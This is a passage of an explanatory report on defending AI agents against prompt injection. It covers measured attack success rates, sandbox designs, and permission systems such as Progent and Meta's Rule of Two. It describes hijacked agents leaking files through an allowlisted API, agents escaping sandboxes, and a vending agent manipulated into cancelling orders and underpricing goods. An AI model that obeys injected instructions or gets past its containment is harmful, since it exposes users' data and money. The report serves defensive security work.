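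Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Tool-calling agents were the easiest to attack (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Skill at other tasks was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

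These rates seem too low to be an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because they exclude harmful actions that the agent's final reply reveals. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound because the attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The excluded actions still do harm, since a customer's address sent to a stranger can't be taken back even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the harmful actions also passed the check on the final reply, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

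Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have made attacks more likely to succeed. Kimi K2 was the only model tested both ways. In a later replay of successful attacks, 30% worked against it with reasoning on and 35% with reasoning off.

#### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack developed against a very resistant model therefore has a good chance of working on weaker ones.

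Some attacks also worked across scenarios with hardly any changes. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 versions of it in the set came from one participant.

The replay included Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that had not been in the competition. Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of attacks could explain part of that gap, since participants had written some of them against the older model and none against the newer one.

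### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. The formula is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred:

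| Attempts | Formula, same rate everywhere | Formula, if 37% of scenarios never fall | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The simple formula fails because 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ a lot. The third column assumes that 37% of scenarios resist every attempt and that each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time. The match at ten attempts tests this assumption, but the match at a hundred does not, because the 37% comes from the measured result there.

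The competition had the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If those attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack by chance, but 24 had none.

Models can probably recognise some harmful actions as wrong more easily than others. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they used transcripts of real coding sessions, which resemble safety training data. Attempts are also not independent, since someone who has failed with ten variations of an idea will often fail with the eleventh.

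A hundred failures don't prove that a scenario is safe, though. If an attack works once in 10,000 tries on average, a hundred tries will almost certainly all fail, but someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, participants kept succeeding against every model at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

The grinder firm's agent does one job, so the average over many jobs may not apply to it. In the two-group version of the formula, a hundred malicious emails would achieve nothing if the agent is in the resistant group. If it is in the other group, ten emails would succeed 54% of the time and a hundred almost always. The firm can't tell from the published average which group its agent is in, so it would have to test the agent.

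### Results from 2026 system cards

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards gave separate attack success rates for different kinds of work. Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. *Prompt injection rates* for browser use also come from later cards, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the April card.

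| Model | Setting | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | screen control, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | browser | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Mythos Preview | browser | 0.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

Safeguards added around the model, such as classifiers, helped far more in the browser than in screen control, perhaps because Anthropic had worked specifically on the browser. Anthropic tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, and has used the results to compare older safeguards with improved ones.

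Newer models have not always scored better. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did much worse than Mythos Preview in the browser. In coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, both higher than the 0% for Opus 4.6. The newer models may be less resistant to attacks, or Anthropic may have made the attacks stronger, so rates from different system cards are only roughly comparable.

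The Decoder describes the result for Opus 5, released in July, as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software. But if 2% of attacks succeeded, a random sample of 129 scenarios would still show no successes about 7% of the time. The scenarios tested also weren't a random sample of what attackers will try, because they couldn't include attacks that don't exist yet.

OpenAI's own tests also show a large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Models of the same generation still differ widely. GPT-6 Sol failed on 2.87% of indirect attacks (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026), about 14 times Astra's rate. Both GPT-6 models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

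Both companies also use a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks from its competitions. The attacks' success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies may have used different selections of attacks, so the gap between 2.0% and 8.5% is weak evidence that Claude is safer. The fall within each company's own figures is more reliable evidence of progress.

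Astra did worse on the Gray Swan attacks than OpenAI's internal result suggests. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, the formula predicts at most a 3.1% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so the internal test may over-represent the kinds of attack the model has already learned to resist.

Resistance to injection also doesn't stop a model from leaking data by mistake. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks designed to make errors likely, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.3% of these tests. The rate was about the same (4.5%) when the model also had a policy on when to ask for the user's approval.

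All these models already have successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the system card for Anthropic's newest models on 11 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out six days later. The rates given here are for the earlier versions, and the latest Google model they cover is Gemini 3 Pro.

### How much risk is left

Attacks succeed much less often than they did a year ago. This is also true of attacks written by people outside the companies that develop the models, so the improvement can't come only from developers testing on familiar material. A firm that kept an agent away from outside text in 2025 because of the success rates then has good reason to reconsider, at least for work where a successful attack would do little harm.

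However, the Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed list of attacks. Participants wrote them by April, before Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra existed, whereas an attacker today can tailor attacks to the current model. Automated attackers have also improved. In OpenAI's tests on a copy of the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. A year earlier, people had done better than the automated search that Nasr and colleagues built.

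GPT-Red also succeeded against a real agent, Vendy, which runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office. It got Vendy to lower prices, sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The grinder firm's agent would face similar requests if the firm let it handle refunds and cancellations.

Even an attack with a very low success rate will probably succeed sometimes if it is tried enough times. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, with an average success rate of 0.21%, can expect to get into about 21 of them without knowing in advance which ones are vulnerable.

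If the grinder firm received 1,000 such emails in a year, it could expect about two to succeed at the same average rate. Two wrongful refunds of $40 would cost less than a clerk's daily wage, but two emails containing the whole customer database would be a disaster. Resisting 99.79% of attacks doesn't limit what the agent can send when an attack succeeds.

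## Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, even when an attack gets past the model. If a password was never in the sandbox, it can't leak from there, whether through an attack, a user's carelessness or a model finding an unexpected way to finish its task.

Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people online, and fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's professional and university networks, so the figure is only a rough indication.

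### What a sandbox shares with the computer around it

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much access they give the code inside to the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

The lightest sandboxes are operating-system rules on an ordinary process. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux can start a command with limits on which folders it may read or change and whether it may use the network. The command still shares a kernel with the user's other programs, so if it exploits a kernel flaw, it can escape the rules and may reach everything on the computer. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool of this kind that isn't meant to protect against kernel flaws. The paper recommends a virtual machine when hostile users share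 a computer.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw puts every container on the machine at risk. gVisor, a Google project, adds a second kernel between the container and the host's. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Malicious code would have to break gVisor first, and even then it would have only limited access to the host's kernel. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), a post on the project's blog, describes a setup that runs OpenClaw and two other existing agents, each in its own gVisor sandbox.

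A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel and runs on top of a hypervisor, the software that divides the real hardware between machines. A flaw in the VM's kernel exposes only what is inside the VM. To reach the host, an attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the simulated devices, such as disks and network cards. A microVM reduces that risk by leaving out most of these devices. Amazon uses one called Firecracker to run its cloud customers' code. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* cautions that a VM isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the VM's security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the device software.

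| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What a break exposes | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | the kernel and any files the rules allow | the whole computer | about 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| Ordinary container | the kernel | the computer and its other containers | about 60–300 ms |
| Container with gVisor | limited access to the kernel | the computer, if the attacker also breaks the kernel | about 200 ms |
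| MicroVM (Firecracker) | the hypervisor and hardware | the VM's contents, or the computer if the hypervisor breaks | about 100–125 ms |

### Start-up time

Most of these times come from a rough comparison by Wang and Zheng. They benchmarked only Docker and their own tool, which added about 5 milliseconds to a command. The upper figure for Firecracker comes from Anthropic. The lower figure for containers comes from *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), which measured 59 to 65 milliseconds for runc, the low-level program that launches a container. That measurement excludes the other work Docker does around runc.

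By these estimates, a microVM starts faster than a Docker container even though it isolates code more strongly. Starting a new microVM for every step would add at most 1.25 seconds to the earlier 60-second, ten-step task.

Loading software into the sandbox can take far longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages and whose image was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. The full 17.4-second wait would make the ten-step task 29% longer.

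A snapshot, which is a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory with the software already loaded, avoids most of this delay. Sivaraman and colleagues restored snapshots in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, though each held only one of the three packages. A snapshot containing everything would be slow to restore, and nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will need. In 31% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The Readie system therefore keeps several small snapshots and picks the one that should be ready soonest, which made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing approaches.

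*SpecBox* (2026) applies speculative execution to the same problem. It starts the sandbox the model will most likely need while the model is still generating its request.

Some sandboxes also slow the work itself. Anthropic estimates that gVisor barely slows pure calculation but makes simple system calls take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages and building software involve opening and closing many files, so gVisor probably suits a support agent better than a coding agent. It adds very little delay to network calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds per connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model call.

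### One command, from file to network

Suppose a developer at the grinder firm has asked Claude Code to fix a bug in the online shop, and the agent now runs a command to upload the fix to GitHub. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains how the file and network checks work.

1. The harness checks the command against its permission rules and starts it inside the sandbox. Any program that the command launches has the same limits.
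2. The command opens the project's files, and the operating system checks each path. By default, the command can read almost the whole computer but write only in the project folder.
3. The command tries to contact github.com. It has no direct connection, so the request goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network traffic.
4. The proxy compares the name of the site with its allowlist. If github.com is on the list, the request goes through. If it isn't, the harness asks the user, or refuses automatically if an administrator has chosen that setting.
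5. GitHub requires a login. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the login token. It checks that the agent is uploading only to the branch (a separate line of changes) set for the task, then attaches the token, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes.

An attacker who hijacks this agent can misuse the token for whatever the proxy permits, but can't copy it and use it elsewhere.

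The file and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any private key it can read, and without a file limit, it could change the system's settings to give itself network access. Claude Code lets commands read so much by default that the privacy of most of the developer's files depends on the network limit. Users can also block the agent from reading particular folders.

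Keeping credentials outside the sandbox takes some care on a developer's own computer, because developers often store access tokens in settings that every new command inherits. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that a command the agent starts will receive those tokens even if the agent never opens the file that contains them. To prevent this, Magpie launches the agent through a wrapper that gives it a clean set of settings.

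Encryption limits what a proxy can check. An ordinary proxy can check only the name of the site a command requests, and Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to use an approved name to reach an unlisted site. It also can't add a token to an encrypted message. A company can have the proxy decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but then every sandbox needs the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, a custom tool outside the sandbox can take the agent's request and log in to the service on the agent's behalf.

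Some of Claude Code's defaults favour convenience over security. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may ask the user for permission to run it outside. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead, and an agent that controls the screen works on the user's real desktop.

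### Anthropic's three designs

On 25 May 2026, Anthropic published an account of how it contains Claude in three products. Willison praised the account's detail, because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, and without that documentation outsiders can't tell how far to trust the sandboxes.

| Product | Where the code runs | Sandbox | What a hijacked agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
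| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | files from that session |
| Claude Code | the developer's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | the project folder |
| Claude Cowork | the user's computer | virtual machine | the folder the user chose |

The chat service claude.ai can write and run code, but only in a container with a temporary file system. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so the main danger is that one customer's code could reach another customer's data or Anthropic's own systems. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace there and can't open files on the user's computer.

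Claude Code needs access to a developer's files and shell to be of much use. Anthropic first had it ask the user before any change, command or network request, which seemed reasonable to Anthropic because developers can read a shell command and judge the risk. But users soon paid less attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets Claude Code do most work inside it without asking.

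Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic can't expect most of its users to recognise a command that deletes files, so it wanted a limit that doesn't depend on their judgement. The VM can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user can make the selected folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Login details stay in the host's password store, and the VM receives a token with limited permissions that Anthropic can cancel separately.

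By the same reasoning, the grinder firm might give its developers a local sandbox and its clerks a VM. Expertise doesn't guarantee safety, though, since an Anthropic employee pasted the credential-stealing prompt in the exercise described earlier.

The VM made Cowork less reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so Claude couldn't respond if the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the VM and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the VM still limits which files and sites the code can reach.

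Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, partly because some of them need to work with databases or other programs on the user's computer. This change seems more significant because a hijacked model can now call tools that run outside the VM. The safety of those tools therefore depends on which servers the user or administrator has installed.

### Codex and Docker Sandboxes

OpenAI has made similar choices for Codex. *Agent approvals & security* describes a local sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with a system-call filter on Linux. Commands can write only in the workspace and have no network access by default. Users can also make particular files unreadable while keeping the rest of the workspace writable, which would help a developer who keeps passwords next to the code.

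Network access is easy to misconfigure because turning it on lets commands contact any site unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that enforces domain rules.

In the cloud, Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container can use the network and the customer's secrets to install software. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer has allowed internet access. This protects the secrets without a proxy to attach them to requests, but it only works if the agent can finish its task without logging in anywhere. The grinder firm's support agent couldn't work this way because it needs the customer database throughout its task.

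In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex for its own staff. Its network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents on a developer's computer and isolates them more strongly than Codex or Claude Code does by default. It uses a microVM and a proxy on the host. Docker treats the microVM as the main protection and the network rules as an additional layer.

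OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that companies building their own agents use isolated computing such as VMs, with separate environments for users who must not share data. This is stricter than the local Codex sandbox, probably because a company's server may run code for many customers at once, while a developer's laptop usually has one user.

### Settings that took effect too early

Before working in a new folder, Claude Code prompts the user to decide whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had answered.

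In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review someone's proposed changes. The project's settings file contains a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code used to read these settings while starting up, so an attacker's command ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings.

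Claude Code had accepted a stranger's file as part of its own configuration because the file was on the user's disk. The isolation software had not failed. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

### Files sent out through an approved domain

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist must include api.anthropic.com. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

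Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the VM. It inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests with the session's own token, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

Anthropic now argues that each allowlist entry grants the agent every function it can reach at that address, though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. An agent allowed to contact api.anthropic.com, for example, could also upload files to anyone's account. OpenAI's policy for its own staff allows every subdomain of openai.com, so it presumably needs a similar check on which account a request uses. Docker gives a similar warning about GitHub, where an attacker can publish content and an agent can post private data.

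The grinder firm's short allowlist has the same problem. It includes the mail server, which can deliver a message to anyone, and the customer database, which may have functions the agent never needs, such as exporting or deleting records.

Wang and Zheng's tool lets a company write narrower rules that permit only particular kinds of request to particular pages, such as reading from a service but not posting to it. Enforcing such a rule on encrypted traffic again requires a proxy that can decrypt it. The rule would stop an ordinary upload but not data hidden in a web address.

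Even a precise rule about which requests an agent can send may not limit whose data it can use. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of an agent that handles gym reservations, whose permissions specified which part of the booking service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can't fix this, because the request goes to a permitted destination in a permitted form.

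### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour. When their security teams assessed Cowork, they found that the VM isolating Claude also hides its activity from this software, which detects only a single running VM.

Administrators can export Cowork's event logs, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading them afterwards does not replace live monitoring. A company that has to monitor every machine may therefore have the most difficulty approving the strongest sandbox.

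Endpoint software can still see a process restricted by operating-system rules, although it may not show why the process did something. For its own staff, OpenAI combines this software's records with Codex's logs. When the software reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI agent checks the logs for the user's original request, the tool calls and any approvals. The security team then uses the agent's analysis to decide whether the event was an attack, an honest mistake or normal work.

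### Whether a sandbox is enough

Anthropic reports that the established components held in all three products, and that the flaws were in the software it wrote around them. It concludes that developers should be wary of custom parts. This makes sense, because people have spent years attacking gVisor and the major hypervisors, while few have tested a company's new proxy. But the evidence is one company's record of its own products up to May, and can include only the failures it knew about.

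Containment can also fail after the agent has finished. In July, Pillar Security published a series of write-ups on coding agents. Miner (2026) explains in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that the agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote a file in a folder it was allowed to change, and that a trusted program outside the sandbox later read the file and ran a command. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that leading products were vulnerable.

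If a developer runs an agent's tests outside the sandbox, any hostile code in them has the developer's full access. A VM doesn't prevent this if it shares a folder with the host. The risk is hard to remove because people use coding agents to write code they intend to run.

Some designs reduce the danger. Codex makes certain folders read-only even inside the workspace, including those that hold its own settings and the records of Git, a version-control program many other tools rely on. Anthropic suggests a file system that stores the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone accepts them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs agents in microVMs and controls file by file which changes may return to the host. Someone reviewing a large set of changes can still miss a harmful line.

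The established components may also be less dependable against agents that are good at hacking. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes 2026 tests in which supposedly isolated agents reached outside systems. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who tested OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain such a model, because ordinary VM software has too many parts to attack.

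*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) also considers existing isolation insufficient. Agent sandboxes usually have a supervisor program that enforces the rules, holds the credentials and keeps the logs. If the agent breaks into the supervisor, all of those protections fail together. Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in separate VMs and uses processor features to protect each from the other and from the host. An agent that took over its entire VM would still have to send every file and network request through the supervisor.

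In tests on a development board, this cut network throughput by 51% to 70%, though the researchers expect little effect on typical agent tasks. Airlock doesn't protect against misuse of services that the rules permit, so without a more precise rule, it would have let Cowork's files go to the attacker's account, as the original proxy did.

Separate sandboxes may not keep agents from affecting one another either. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that hostile instructions could spread between agents through whatever they share, such as email or documents. If the grinder firm ran its support and coding agents in different VMs, both could still read the same customer complaint.

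The weaknesses of VMs matter more for some agents and attackers than for others. A company testing a model's hacking ability has good reason to distrust ordinary VM software. Someone who wants the grinder firm's customer list doesn't need to break a hypervisor if the support agent can already email the list to them. The firm would probably gain more from restricting which records the agent can look up and whom it can write to than from replacing gVisor with a VM.

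## Restricted tools and permissions

The support agent's mail tool works outside any sandbox. A sandbox can't distinguish an email replying to a customer from one containing a stolen customer list, because both leave through a permitted tool. Limits on tools restrict each request by its operation, whose record it involves, and its recipient or sum.

Rule checks and operating-system sandboxes work best together. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a rule check before each action cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 43.6%, and the sandbox accounted for much of the further reduction.

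### Limits on the support agent

The simplest limit is read-only access, which some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used. The database can enforce it through an account without write permission. Leaving write tools off the model's list gives weaker protection, because a general query tool may still accept a command that deletes a record. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that changes live data.

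Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, because a search query can still carry a customer's address to an outside server. A firm therefore has to check where each read tool sends its requests as well as what the tool can change.

A wrapper interface is a small program that sits between the model and a powerful tool and offers only a few operations. The firm could replace a general "send email" tool with one that takes only the text of a reply and fills in the address itself. It could also replace the customer search with a lookup that returns only the sender's orders, so the model has no field for entering another customer's name.

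The wrapper's code enforces this, so a mistake in that code can undo it. For example, anyone can forge the "from" address of an email and add a different "reply-to" address. If the wrapper uses the "from" address to find the order but sends its answer to the "reply-to" address, a stranger receives someone else's order details.

A firm can also give the agent the same permissions as a particular person, enforced by the systems that hold the data. A clerk can open every record, so anyone who hijacked an agent with a clerk's permissions could do the same. Copying the customer's permissions is much safer, and it follows the rule that David C repeats about text from outside parties.

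Mirrored permissions are hard to maintain when several systems have their own access rules. Conflicting rules can also block legitimate work. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a customer-service policy under which the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another prohibited. Developers also disagree about whose identity an agent should have. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends an identity separate from any employee's, so that logs show who did what. Anthropic expects that the answer may be a mixture of the agent's own identity and the user's permissions.

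Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. In OpenAI's description, each task gets a token tied to the agent, the person who started the task and the task's purpose. The harness exchanges this token for narrower ones, each briefly valid for one action on one system, which checks the token it receives. A stolen token soon becomes useless, but an injected email takes effect during the task, while the token is still valid. In an emergency, staff have to both stop the agent and revoke its tokens, because doing one doesn't necessarily do the other.

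Finally, the firm can restrict the arguments of a call. It might allow refunds only to the original card and only up to $40. OpenAI advises enforcing such rules as close as possible to where the action takes effect, so the payment service should refuse a larger sum even if the harness lets the request through. A limit per call still allows 25 refunds of $40, so the firm would need a daily limit too.

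A tool call can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is expiring and pays to renew it. The rules allow both the supplier and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

Rules on tool arguments can make an agent more useful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a forbidden change can silently ruin a task, while a refusal gives the agent a chance to correct itself. These rules only work if software can apply them using stored data. It can check a 30-day return limit against the order date, but not whether a complaint deserves a goodwill payment.

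A customer service agent can be restricted to replying only to the sender of an email. Since the sender may be an attacker, this rule works much better if the agent's lookup tool returns only the sender's record. A hijacked agent could then email the attacker little more than his own order history, though it might still promise him a refund.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

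- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers damage such as deleted records.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant similar to the support agent. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The grinder firm's customers are strangers, so it can't limit mail to trusted senders, and its agent can't find an order without customer data. The firm therefore needs a clerk to check every reply.

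An agent's configuration may also change partway through a session. For example, it could do research on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send anything out.

The rule is easy to remember, but it treats each property as something an agent either has or lacks. An agent that can see one order and an agent that can see the whole database both count as having access to private data, though the second can do far more harm. Meta says the rule should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

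Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram, which labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because an agent that reads strangers' mail and can send mail, but has no customer data, could still send fraudulent messages from the firm's address.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a user may approve a request without reading it. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that asking for approval shifts the burden to the user. Meta also says the rule is a poor fit for background work, where stopping to ask a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

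### How Progent checks a call

A policy system applies argument rules to every tool call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one that sits between an agent and its tools, so developers can add it with few or no changes to the agent. Each rule contains an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the arguments and an action to take on refusal. In simplified notation, a policy for the support agent might contain:

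```
allow   get_order      when order = 48213
allow   send_email     when to = "anna@example.com"
forbid  issue_refund   when amount > 40
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It would block a $30 refund under this policy because no rule allows it.

People can write fixed rules that apply to every task, and these take priority over the rules a language model writes for each task. The model writes its rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside text. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more.

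In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.

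The injection might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical statements, to test whether a new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If the new policy allows no such call, Progent applies it at once. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. In tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

When Progent refuses a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error that explains the refusal and suggests trying another way. It normally returns an error, so in the example the agent goes on to post the summary.

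### Fewer attacks, but often fewer finished tasks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions was approved. The share of tasks completed changed little. The first policy, without later changes, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

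Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires, or one that only changes what the agent writes to the user. Its evaluation excluded two attacks that persuade an agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another.

Several other groups have since tested Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model both as the agent and to write the rules. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve each attack after seeing whether it had worked. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared Progent with their own system. The table shows results without and then with Progent.

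| Study | Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → about 5% | 81% → 68% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | up to 7 points lower |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45% → 27%, under attack |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53% → 7% |

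Progent greatly reduced attacks in every test. It also resisted attackers who adapted, unlike most of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty and colleagues' attack on the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they caution that disguising the attack may also have made the agent less likely to follow it.

The effect on useful work varies far more. AgentDojo tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, and only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li and colleagues built tasks that take about seven steps and involve more tools. On these tasks, the rule-writing model's mistakes accumulated until Progent had blocked almost every useful tool. Li and colleagues probably tested an earlier version, since they cite Progent under a former title, but the drop is large enough that a company should test Progent on its own tasks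 first. Progent can also be slow, as a task needed about 15 times as many model calls in tests by Narisetty and colleagues.

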